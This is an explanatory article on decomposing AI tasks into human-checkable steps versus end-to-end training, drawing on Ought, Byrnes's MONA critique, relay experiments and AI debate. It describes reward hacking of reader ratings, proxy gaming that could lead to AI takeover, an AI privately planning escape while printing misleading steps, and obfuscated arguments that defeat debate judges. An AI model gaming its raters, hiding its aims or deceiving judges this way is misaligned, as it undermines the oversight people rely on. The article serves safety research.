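# Decomposing tasks into human-understandable steps for safer AI, and the risks of end-to-end training

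## Splitting a task among model calls, and two ways to train the result

Task decomposition means dividing a task into smaller sub-tasks, each with a purpose that a person can state and check. In AI safety, the term refers to a proposal for building systems out of language models. Developers would give each sub-task to a separate run of a model, keep the text passed between runs readable, and train each part on how well it does its own job. The main alternative is end-to-end training, in which developers adjust all the parts together so that the final result scores better. Supporters of decomposition worry that end-to-end training produces systems whose inner steps nobody can check, and that it favors results that merely look good.

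### Calls, pipelines and a question about iron

In a model call, a program sends a language model some text, called the prompt, and the model returns some text. Nothing carries over to the next call unless the program copies it into the next prompt. A pipeline is a program that makes several model calls and passes the output of some to others. An intermediate output is the text passed from one step to the next.

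In its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, Ought, the research organization that developed the research assistant Elicit, gave the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. They start by clarifying what kind of iron they mean, which benefits matter, and what would settle the decision. They then search for candidate papers and screen each one, keeping only those that address the question in people similar to them, are randomized controlled trials (experiments that assign people to treatments by chance) or meta-analyses of such trials, and have a tolerable risk of bias. The last step is to synthesize the remaining studies into an answer or, if none remain, to relax the question and search again. Ought concedes that the procedure is crude.

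In a pipeline for this task, one call might turn the vague question into a precise one and another might write search terms. An ordinary search engine returns, say, 40 papers. The program makes three screening calls for each paper, 120 in all, and a line of plain code discards the papers that fail. A final call summarizes the remaining papers. The call that decides whether paper 17 is a randomized trial receives only that paper and that question, not the user's original question or the other calls' verdicts. A user who distrusts the summary can open the record, find that paper 17 was a survey, and correct that step alone.

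The hope behind such designs is called factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The iron review suits this approach unusually well because one can judge paper 17 without having read paper 18. Many other problems are harder to divide into independent parts.

### Rewards, and how they go wrong

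In reinforcement learning a system learns from scores instead of worked examples. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, set out the standard account. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action; the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. The value of a state $s$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

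$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi, s_0 = s\right]$$

Training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward. For a language model that writes the iron review, the state is the text so far, an action is the next fragment of text, and the reward might be a reader's rating of the finished summary. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, a reward model, to predict them.

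The reader wants to make the right decision about iron, and a rating is only a proxy for that. A model trained on reader ratings could learn to write confident summaries with many citations because they rate well, whether or not the cited trials are good. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. The reader cannot judge the trials from the summary alone, and evidence on whether the supplement helped arrives months later, if at all.

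### How the work divides, and what the training judges

Ought places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems break tasks into steps that humans can understand, and their reasoning steps are supervised directly. Outcome-based systems are optimized end to end, with supervision of the final results.

Each definition combines two choices. A developer decides whether the system splits the work across many calls or does it in one when it runs, and whether to train it with process-based or outcome-based feedback. Process-based feedback is given on each step itself, without waiting for the result, while outcome-based feedback depends only on the final result. The two choices are independent, so the iron review can be built with any of the four combinations.

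| | Training judges the steps | Training judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| **One call** | The model receives all 40 papers and writes out its screening, its reasoning and its verdict in a single answer. A medical librarian marks each written step as sound or unsound, and the marks train the model. | The model writes the same kind of answer. Readers rate the verdict only, and their ratings train the model. |
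| **Many calls** | Each step learns from feedback on its own job. The screening step learns from the librarian's judgments of which papers report randomized trials, and the synthesis step from marks for how well it reflects the studies it received. | The same steps run in the same order, but readers' ratings of the final summary train all of them. |

Ought's process-based systems sit at the bottom left and its outcome-based systems mostly at the top right, where today's reasoning models also belong. The top left covers feedback on a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes within a single call before it answers. The bottom right is the easiest to misjudge because its systems differ from those at the bottom left only in the source of the learning signal, and both have the same steps, the same names and the same readable text between steps.

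A developer can also mix the two kinds of feedback within one pipeline. Ought gives the example of a question-answering system in which people supervise the steps that extract and summarize text, while the step that writes search queries learns from ratings of the final answers, as in OpenAI's web-browsing model WebGPT. Training the search step this way would probably do limited harm in the iron review, because an odd query is still useful if it finds good trials, and any strange papers it returns still have to pass screening.

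What counts as a step depends on the level of description. The librarian's judgment about paper 17 concerns one step of the review, but it concerns the final result of the screening call, and nobody supervises the computation inside that call. Ought accepts that neural networks always belong partly to the outcome-based regime, because training adjusts each layer according to how well the whole network performs. Decomposition therefore leaves opaque computation in place, but limits how much can happen between two points where a person can inspect the work.

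### Four dimensions of a process

Even people who favor "process" can mean several things by it. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Ought, distinguishes four dimensions: causality, content, designer and purpose.

Content is what the steps do. They might bring in more of a long document, call an external tool such as a search engine, or apply several criteria to one question, and the iron review does all of these. The designer is whoever decides how the steps fit together. In the iron review, a programmer fixed the order in advance, but a model could decide during the run which studies deserve a closer look, since decomposing a task is itself a sub-task a model can perform. Purpose is what the decomposition should achieve: better performance, closeness to an ideal way of reasoning, or easier supervision. A decomposition can serve one of these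 aims without serving the others. Splitting 40 papers into batches of ten to fit them in a prompt may improve the answer, but a careful reviewer would not recognize it as a step of reasoning.

Reppert and colleagues treat supervision separately, as checking the outputs or behavior of individual steps. A developer can use these checks for training, but also to repair the program, catch errors during a run, or decide whether to trust an answer. The checker may be a developer, a user or a language model. A checker without the correct answer can judge the steps only by their logic and consistency.

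Causality is about whether the reasoning contributed to the answer at all, and it matters most for safety. Suppose that in a single call, the model writes that three of the 40 trials meet the criteria, that they report a modest benefit in people with low iron, and that the user should therefore take the supplement. Nothing in the text proves that the conclusion came from the three trials. The model may have based its answer on a view about iron it picked up in training, without using the reasoning it wrote. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how well written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, and a chain of thought is not guaranteed to be faithful.

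A pipeline can better show whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer. One call writes the reasoning, and a second call receives that text but no other information that would let it solve the task directly. If the second call answers correctly more often than chance, the reasoning must have contributed. In the iron review, the synthesis call would receive extracts from the three surviving trials and no other information about iron.

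That condition is hard to meet. Any current language model has learned a lot about iron, so the word "iron" in the prompt may be enough for it to answer from memory without using the extracts, just as a model can reach an answer without relying on its chain of thought. A developer could replace the word with "compound A" throughout. The answer would then have to rest on the extracts, but the model could no longer use what it knows about sensible doses. In practice, the guarantee that the answer rests on the extracts varies in strength. It is strongest for facts that the model could not have known beforehand, such as the contents of an obscure trial.

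It also shows only that the last call used the intermediate output. Whatever is masked, it cannot show whether that output affected the call through the meaning a human reader would give it.

### What MuZero's "world model" models

Ought uses MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of a system whose components have sensible names but no enforced meaning. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, reported that MuZero matched the best existing program at Go without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. It has three parts. A representation network turns what the program observes, such as a Go board, into a hidden state, a set of numbers. A dynamics network, which looks like a model of the world in a diagram, takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the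 next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. The program chains these networks together to search through possible continuations before it moves.

The training objective gives it a narrower job. MuZero takes a stretch of real play, runs the dynamics network forward for $K$ steps (five in the original work) along the moves actually made, and minimizes

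$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[d_r(\hat r_k, r_k) + d_v(\hat v_k, z_k) + d_p(\hat p_k, \pi_k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Hats mark the network's predictions, and each $d$ measures how far a prediction is from its target. The first term compares the predicted reward with the reward received, $r_k$. The second compares the predicted value with a target $z_k$ computed from later play, and the third compares the predicted policy with the policy $\pi_k$ that the search produced. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. No term compares a hidden state with a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct what the program observed.

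MuZero also clearly passes the causality test. Its prediction network receives only the hidden state, so every policy and value depends on it. Evidently, a hidden state can be used without being meaningful.

That the hidden states need not carry the obvious meaning does not show that they lack it, and several groups have looked. de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on a toy problem whose true state is just the position and speed of a car. The hidden states reproduced much of that layout, though nobody had trained for it. The same authors then traced one sequence of play by two routes, encoding each real state with the representation network and rolling the dynamics network forward from the start. The two paths ran through different regions of the hidden space. Two components that ought to agree on what the third state looks like had no common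 notation for it. (Ought describes MuZero's networks as optimized to be internally consistent; in this sense of consistency, they are not.)

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder to MuZero, a network trained alongside the others to redraw the board or screen from the hidden state. In Go and the simpler board game Gomoku, the redrawn boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. The decoder redrew Atari screens less accurately and could not draw the ball in Breakout. These hidden states are probably more readable than those of plain MuZero, because the decoder's errors helped shape them during training. Readability had to be added as a separate training objective, but this changed playing strength little overall in these games. A separate study by He and colleagues found that the value predictions of MuZero's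 learned model grew worse for policies further from those that had generated its training data, whereas an accurate simulator would do equally well for any policy.

The same thing could happen to the iron pipeline. Suppose its developers start with steps that work as labeled, then train all of them on readers' ratings. Suppose also that readers like summaries with striking numbers, which small uncontrolled studies often supply. Runs in which the screening step wrongly passes such a study as randomized will then score higher, and training will reinforce the wrong answer. After enough rounds, "randomized: yes" will mean something closer to "readers will like the summary better if it includes this study," even though the step's label hasn't changed. Ought expects that end-to-end training in general will soon make the components impossible to interpret in isolation.

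MuZero is imperfect evidence for that forecast because its hidden states never had a human meaning, whereas the models in a pipeline pass English between steps and start out using it in the ordinary way. Experiments on language models are needed to measure how quickly training on results moves them away from that ordinary usage.

### Where the idea comes from

Much of this goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described approval-directed agents in the mid-2010s. At each step, such an agent takes the action that an overseer (a person, or a person aided by models) would rate highest after thinking it over, instead of the action that best serves some distant goal. An overseer can only rate what they understand, and iterated amplification was an attempt to extend what they can rate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei,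 2018) built up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier sub-problems, and tested the method on algorithmic tasks. In the simplest variant, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the pair's answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model as helper. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that very general capability could come from many task-focused AI services instead of one unitary agent. Ought places these services midway along its spectrum from process-based to outcome-based systems, because they have clear roles but each trains on outcomes. Ought says its essay contains almost no new ideas, and credits Christiano and the DeepMind researcher Jonathan Uesato for whatever is new. The essay was meant to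 persuade developers to build process-based systems now, before outcome-based ones become too entrenched to replace.

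## The argument for supervising steps rather than results

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained in a 2022 essay why their organization, Ought, had committed to process-based systems. They claim that supervising steps lets people apply AI to tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, and that it avoids the danger of systems gaming the measure of their results. They also claim that building a system from small parts connected by readable text leaves less room for hidden knowledge or goals. Finally, they claim that end-to-end training is hard to undo once developers depend on it. The claim about late results could hold even if AI never became dangerous, while the others depend on how capable systems will behave and what their developers will tolerate.

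### Tasks whose results come too late

People often trust a piece of work before they have seen any result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by the sediment around them, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when the layer formed. Nobody can check these dates directly. Ought wants people to be able to trust AI in the same way on decades-long forecasts, policy, institutional planning and alignment research, where data on outcomes is expensive or impossible to get.

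Developers can quickly collect data on whether a video holds someone's attention, whether a short conversation persuades, or whether a new molecule is toxic. If AI improves mainly where feedback is fast, it will get good at persuasion and at designing toxins before it gets good at helping people decide how to respond to them. Ought discusses this as a question of differential capabilities, meaning which abilities advance before others.

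Judging steps is much faster than waiting for results. If a model makes a thirty-year forecast today, its developers will have replaced it many times before the outcome is known, but a person can judge in an afternoon whether the forecast started from a sensible base rate (how often similar things have happened before). Ought makes a similar comparison for a business adviser. An adviser trained on returns learns to take actions that look good in hindsight, while one trained on process learns to take actions that look good in foresight to a supervisor who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly.

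It is hard to dispute that outcomes are scarce, but less certain that people know which steps to ask for. Ought says the fundamental problem is breaking long tasks into short, independently meaningful ones, and makes its promise conditional on solving it. One commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* worried that nobody has the right processes to give these models, and that a fixed procedure could limit their creativity.

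Trust in a procedure also depends on outcomes observed in the past. Medical reviewers, for example, prefer randomized trials partly because weaker designs have misled them before. Thirty-year forecasting has few such track records, so an overseer may rate its steps by little more than how reasonable they sound. The claim is therefore most convincing for work like the iron review, where many earlier cases have tested the method even though the result for one reader comes late or never.

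When outcomes are unavailable, developers can instead train on people's ratings of the finished work. A reader can rate a thirty-year forecast today, but a model can learn to game such ratings.

### Measures that a system can game

No one knows how to turn an objective such as "avoid side effects that we would dislike if we understood them" into a training score, so developers use proxies such as readers' ratings. Ought argues that as systems become more capable, more and more optimization goes into raising these proxies. Some system will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that raises the proxies more easily than doing the job. Ought is considering a world, perhaps two to five decades away, in which AI does most economically valuable work with few humans involved, and where this kind of gaming could lead to an AI takeover.

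The argument applies even if the system is not malicious. If training favors the best-rated of ten summaries of the iron trials, differences in honest quality will probably decide which one wins. Among a million summaries, a few will happen to exploit some weakness of the reader, perhaps a liking for precise percentages, and one of those may well beat every honest summary. The ratings have the same flaw in both cases, but a wider search is more likely to find summaries that exploit it. The danger is small where the measure captures nearly everything people want, as with winning at Go.

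Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the essay, doubted that complex modular systems are easier to make safe. If he knew what outcome a machine learning system was optimized for and in what environment, he thought he could predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. An adversary can break both, but for the learned system, developers can probably generate the damaging inputs automatically and guard against them. So he found it plausible that when human supervision is limited, it should go into specifying the outcome better.

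Supervising steps takes a lot of work. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, credits Uesato and colleagues with the example of training a model to design processors. The trainers can measure a chip's power consumption and area, but they need detailed knowledge of chip layout to judge the steps of the design.

This is persuasive for chips, because low power and small area are close to what the customer wants. It applies poorly to the iron review, because no rewording of the question put to readers will make their ratings reflect their health next year. A reply to Vendrov also argued that a system optimized for an outcome in one range of situations, by people who don't understand how it achieves that outcome, may misbehave outside that range. Its maintainers would worry about this even if they did not care about catastrophic risk. Vendrov's confidence in his predictions is therefore most reasonable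 within the environment where the system was trained.

Ratings of steps are also proxies, so a model can learn to write steps that look better than they are. Ignoring outcomes only prevents a system from gaming the outcome measure. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic endorsed what it called process-oriented learning on three grounds: experts would continue to understand the steps because someone would have to justify each one to them, systems would not be rewarded for succeeding by inscrutable or harmful means, and people or their proxies would penalize steps such as deception or acquiring resources. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. All three grounds assume that the judge can recognize a bad step. That is a fair assumption when the judge is checking whether a paper reports a randomized trial, but a much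 weaker one when the judge is evaluating a thirty-page plan.

### How much a part can hide

Part of Ought's approach is to limit both the computation inside any one opaque component and the amount of unreadable information that passes between components. Ought is most worried about models that "can hide extensive knowledge from us," to the point of having developed whole branches of science that people cannot follow. It thinks such a model is the most likely to pursue aims of its own that training failed to remove, and that tight limits on computation and memory lower the risk. Ought presents this as a complement to research on interpreting the internals of neural networks, because less depends on that research succeeding when the decomposition is better.

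Although the inside of each screening call in the iron review is opaque, a call can pass a plan to another call only by writing it into its output, where a person could find it. An agent that works alone for five hours with private notes does not have this limit.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, built the best-known criticism on this fact. He imagines an AI that is told to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The AI thinks for a while and prints a proposed step, then thinks again while carrying it out and prints the next one. From time to time, people audit a printout and train the AI on their verdict. Although the printouts look like a process when read in sequence, each is the outcome of the black-box thinking just before it, so Byrnes found it "almost a shell game" to call the arrangement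 process-based. The term blurred the developers' plan for training and deployment with the hope that the printouts would describe everything relevant that was going on. The AI might spend its time working out how to escape, then print whatever text would help it do so.

This was his first reaction to the pitch, which he had taken from Ought's essay among other places. After a long exchange with the writer Holden Karnofsky, he concluded that Karnofsky's version of the idea (which researchers now also call MONA, for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) never relied on seeing the thinking at all. It relies on where the training signal goes:

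1. The AI thinks inside a sealed environment, with no live internet access and no contact with people, for as long as five hours and in any form it likes.
2. It proposes one action in the outside world, such as sending a certain email.
3. In a small fraction of cases, people stop there and judge how reasonable the proposal looks, without carrying it out.
4. Training on that judgment adjusts only what the AI did since its previous proposal.

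Under these rules, training never reinforces an action because it worked in the real world. An AI that happened to gain a little money or influence on the way to a good result would get no credit for doing so. Byrnes agrees that this deals with the gradual growth of power-seeking through training. He accepts that the AI would still learn to make its proposals look better to auditors than they are, but agrees with Karnofsky that this is unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

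He does not think the rules deal with an AI that has developed its own long-term aims and acts on them only when it has a real chance. Thinking well in private for five hours requires planning, inventing new strategies and predicting what the auditors will say, and training strengthens all of these skills. An AI with its own aims could use the same skills to choose a proposal that starts an irreversible plan.

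Byrnes says he is not discussing Ought's version, which he takes to depend on restricting the black-box computation. But his passing remark about that restriction is relevant to every pipeline. If each stretch of thinking involves only a little computation, he stops worrying about a sudden betrayal and starts to doubt that the AI can get much useful work done. An hour of brainstorming with a huge scratchpad and a stored copy of the internet is more substantial than a single pass through GPT-4, which is more substantial than a single pass through GPT-2, but he cannot say where on this scale his worry begins.

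Argument alone probably cannot settle whether any size of part is both small enough to be safe and large enough to be useful. Byrnes is pessimistic mainly because of what the auditor would have to do. An AI that is designing an airplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who has not followed the design cannot tell. The auditor must also do more than approve the proposal, because an AI trained only on audits is not rewarded for how the airplane turns out. The audit has to identify this proposal, among a thousand or a million that look similar, as the one that moves the design forward. At the extreme, the auditor must redo much of the project.

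A related problem arises when the AI acts to learn about the world. Suppose it proposes to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can ask whether a person would be unsure, but has no way to check whether the AI is. Some good actions also have no reasons that a supervisor could follow. Expert Go players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

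Byrnes concludes that the alignment tax, the performance a developer gives up for safety, would be very high for advanced AI and might leave it unable to do anything significant. He allows that the tax could be zero or even negative for 2023 systems. He assumes that future AI will learn mainly by a kind of reinforcement learning that he likens to learning in the human brain, and warns that his reasoning may not hold for language models.

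Pipelines of language models seem to avoid part of the airplane problem, because whatever a call uses from the project so far has to be in its prompt, where the auditor can read it too. The prompt may still run to hundreds of pages. The designer can also choose sub-tasks that need little context, as with the screening of paper 17. But the question about the bolts can't be reduced this way, because its value depends on nearly everything the project has found out so far. If most important work is like that, we will lose a lot by keeping the parts small.

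### The pull of the overall score

Even a pipeline that works may not stay a pipeline. Ought calls outcome-based optimization an attractor, a state that systems tend to fall into and then stay in. A team starts with meaningful components and tracks a score for the whole, and at some point it trains everything to raise that score. In some sense, Ought says, this would almost always work on any one metric. The reason is simple. Let $L$ be the overall error of a pipeline with $n$ parts, let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ be the parts' adjustable settings, and let $\hat\theta_1,\dots,\hat\theta_n$ be the settings that result from training each part on its own job. Then

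$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n} L(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)\;\le\; L(\hat\theta_1,\dots,\hat\theta_n)$$

since the settings on the right are among those that joint training could choose. Joint training can at worst match the separately trained pipeline, and it will do better unless every part's own job happened to be exactly what the overall score called for. In practice, training may fail to find the best settings, and a gain on the training data may not carry over to new cases, so "almost always" is about right.

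Going back is harder, because once the iron pipeline's synthesis call has adapted to a screening call that lets through studies with striking numbers, putting in an accurate screening call may lower the ratings. The team would then have to accept that drop for the steps to match their labels again.

Ought suggests that process-based systems could be an attractor too, because an advanced one might protect its own structure. For example, one component might propose changing some weights to improve the results, and another might reject the change because every part must keep a role that makes sense independently of the overall goal. Ought says this pull towards process looks much narrower than the pull towards outcomes. It works only within individual systems, and it assumes a fairly sharp line between parts with a clear role and parts without one.

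Vendrov agreed that such a rule would keep the parts separate, but asked why the people maintaining the system would add it when they face strong pressure to optimize for the outcome. This seems right. The people who would have to add the rule would score better without it, so it needs some outside support. Ought mentions future norms and laws, perhaps resembling existing ones on algorithmic transparency, and the chance that impressive results from process-based feedback would change researchers' tastes.

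Vendrov offered a more commercial reason for hope. A company building a robotic arm could train one network end to end, from camera images to the forces in the joints, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network through a shared way of describing objects. The modular arm is likely to be much cheaper because many other products can share the cost of training the two networks. This saving matters most when training costs more than running the finished system. Vendrov pointed out that few organizations other than the largest ones trained language models from scratch, though he was unsure whether a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a narrower use) should count as process-based or outcome-based.

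Reuse gives developers a reason to keep the boundaries between parts fixed, since many products depend on those boundaries, but not to keep the parts small or train them on process. The shared vision network could be enormous, and its maker could train it entirely on outcomes. Cost pressure may therefore keep systems modular while doing little to limit what could be hidden inside each part.

### What happened in vision and language

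Ought reported in 2022 that process-based systems were ahead, in the sense that most of the world's software used little machine learning and confined it to small, fairly interpretable steps such as ranking search results. But it acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had replaced the more structured systems used at first. Structured systems were much worse in these fields, and nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. OpenAI and DeepMind also had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and Ought believed their researchers leaned towards outcomes even where that worked worse.

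This history is strong evidence about tasks with plentiful labeled answers. A person can label a photograph in seconds, and benchmark builders collected very large numbers of such labels. The history is weaker evidence about policy or long-range forecasting, where no such labels exist. Some of the older systems probably also lost because people had designed the inside of each part by hand, whereas a modern pipeline uses learned models for its parts and fixes only the boundaries between them. Still, the history suggests that developers won't keep a readable structure for its own sake once they can measure that merging the parts improves accuracy. Training on outcomes later did very well in mathematics, where final answers are easy to check.

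Ought says that process-based systems help on the margin even if outcome-based optimization never goes away. It thinks the world would likely be in good shape if, by the time AI transforms the economy, most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based tuning.

They do not say how small, and it surely matters where the tuning happens. One of their examples is a search engine that breaks the question of whether a page is trustworthy into narrower ones, such as whether its author is an expert in the field. Users' scores adjust only the weights the engine uses to combine the answers. The scores don't train the component that judges expertise, so "expert" keeps its meaning. If they did, that meaning could drift, just as the meaning of "randomized" could in the iron review.

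The case for acting early rests on a prediction about how people will react if early advanced systems go wrong. Ought expects them to see that supervising process would have been better, and to switch to process-based systems for the most important uses if those systems are good enough by then to be a realistic option. This assumes that people can survive the failures and trace their cause, but the hidden long-term aims that worry Byrnes might give no such warning. It also assumes that somebody will have learned to split hard problems into pieces that make sense on their own, which was still mostly a hope in 2022.

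## Experiments in which people each saw only part of a problem

Even before language models were capable enough, researchers could test whether hard problems split into self-contained pieces by using people in place of model calls. Each person sees only a fragment of the work or has only a few minutes with it. Ought described such a scheme in its 2018 talk *Factored Cognition*. Each person gets a workspace with one question. They can answer it, write notes on a scratchpad, or send sub-questions to other people, who get their own workspaces. Each person spends at most about 15 minutes, so they can't build up unrecorded knowledge of the problem.

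In principle, such a network of people could run any computer program, since each person could carry out one small instruction. It is less clear whether people who each see so little could come up with the right program. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who gave the talk, thought a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook would be especially hard. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier problems and picked up concepts and hunches. People contributing 15 minutes each would have to replace all that with written records, and he wasn't sure how. He suggested starting by translating parts of the book into explicit statements, so that later contributors could ask whether one follows from another. He admitted that this resembles early, unsuccessful AI research that tried to write reasoning out explicitly. He hoped to do better mainly because a trained model might eventually imitate whole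 branches of the work, so that nobody would have to carry out every step.

### Ten minutes on a programming problem

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018 with input from Ought. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing short programs. A simple one is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, but each player had only ten minutes before passing the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not worked on that problem. The website checks answers automatically.

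The players started 40 problems, worked on them for a total of 48 hours, and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person to solve it. But the time was very unevenly spread. Fifteen problems had five players or fewer and so got at most 50 minutes of work, which might not have been enough for a solo player either.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in all. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code handled the first digit of a number wrongly, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and said that catching up on earlier work sometimes took the whole turn. The same participant made good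 progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem about primes needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which the participant could write without understanding the rest.

The relay seems to have worked best on problems that someone had already decomposed. This is a difficulty for factored cognition, because choosing a good sub-task usually takes some understanding of the whole problem, which is hard to get in ten minutes. The players partly made up for this by labeling notes and striking through dead ends so that their successors would know what to skip, and by spending some turns just tidying the document.

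Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working on such problems. They had not run a rigorous comparison, and players might learn to divide the work better with practice. Goldhaber later said that the experiment had not been particularly informative about factored cognition, since the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the trouble. The test was also incomplete, because every player could see the original problem and everything written so far, and lacked only the time to take it in.

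### Judging claims about an unread review

Ought's next published experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), limited what people could see and asked them to check arguments instead of solving problems. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false (at least 90% in both cases), such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued for the claim, true or false, using sub-claims backed by short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that might undermine each step.

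The judges had not read the review and saw only one step at a time. Some saw a sub-claim with its quotations and rated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the sub-claims, assumed they were all true, and rated the main claim. Ought reports that a judge saw at most about 600 characters of evidence, but gives no time limit. At least four people rated every step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all of its steps passed. The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 ratings.

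People who saw only the main claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, so they could not tell the answer from the claim alone. With arguments that included sub-claims, 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones were accepted under Ought's best setting, an accuracy of 69%. This looks fairly good, because Ought cared most about not accepting false claims.

However, Ought chose that setting, which determined which of a step's ratings counted and how high it had to be, after seeing the data. In the best setting, a step passed if roughly its lowest rating was above 23%, so one very doubtful judge could cause a claim to be rejected. When Ought instead required the median rating to exceed 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, barely better than chance. The rule mattered so much because ratings of the same step varied widely. Simpler arguments, in which the quotations supported the main claim directly,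 reached 65% accuracy, and Ought says that its results do not show whether the extra layer helped. This is disappointing for factored cognition, which depends on extra layers of small steps making it possible to judge harder claims.

The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats." Someone who had read the review would know that the reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered through the text and the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal. Ought describes the situation with $S$ for the claim, $q$ for the quotation and $t$ for the whole text:

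$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

A judge who reasons perfectly from the quotation will still get this wrong, so better judges would not have helped.

They would have helped with another false claim, that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The sub-claims showed only that the reviewer was excited about the film spreading, and his actual reason was its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations. At one intermediate setting, nine false claims passed, and Ought attributed eight of these to judges not noticing that evidence was missing. Twelve true claims failed, half of them because the evidence was indirect. For example, a paragraph can make a film sound good without any single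 sentence stating that it is.

Ought expected better results from larger arguments, simpler steps and rebuttals in the experts' own words, but had not tried them. The choice of claims also favoured the method, because the employees picked ones they thought would suit this kind of argument. Someone who had read the whole review could usually say what was wrong with an argument, but there are some arguments for which even experts can't do this.

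### One false step among a hundred

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. When one gives a long argument, the other picks a step to attack, and they argue about that step alone. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. The judge does not need to read the whole argument, as long as an honest opponent can find the flaw.

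Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate on physics problems with people in all the roles. They chose judges who reasoned well but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. To prevent vagueness, for instance, they let debaters question an opponent's teammate who had not seen how the debate continued. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could say where the error was.

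Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. Nothing indicates which one, so each step is 99% likely to be true. The conclusion needs all 100 steps, so the argument certainly fails. The honest debater may know this from separate evidence against the conclusion, but when the judge asks for the flaw, they can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being false.

Prime numbers provide a real case. A fast test can show that a huge number is not prime without finding its factors, which might take longer than anyone could wait. Suppose the number is the product of two different primes. A dishonest debater who insists that it has no factors can divide the candidates for the smaller one into 100 ranges and claim, range by range, that there is no factor in it. Exactly one of these claims is false, and an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number.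 (Barnes and Christiano's own version uses two ranges.)

A judge could learn to distrust that style of argument, but the arguments about physics looked ordinary. Barnes and Christiano also give a general method in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, a debater picks a statement $A$ that both sides think is 50% likely to be true, and asserts both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$." One of these must be false, because $F$ would be true if both were true. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way. Seven rounds of splitting give 128 steps, each with less than a 1% chance of being false, and twenty rounds give over a million steps.

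Checking every step does not solve the problem, because the false step looks just like the other 99. A judge who accepts any step that is 99% likely to be true will accept all 100, and therefore the conclusion. Multiplying the probabilities does not help either, because it treats the steps as independent and gives $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, when the true probability that all 100 hold is zero. The judge cannot learn from any single step that exactly one of them is false.

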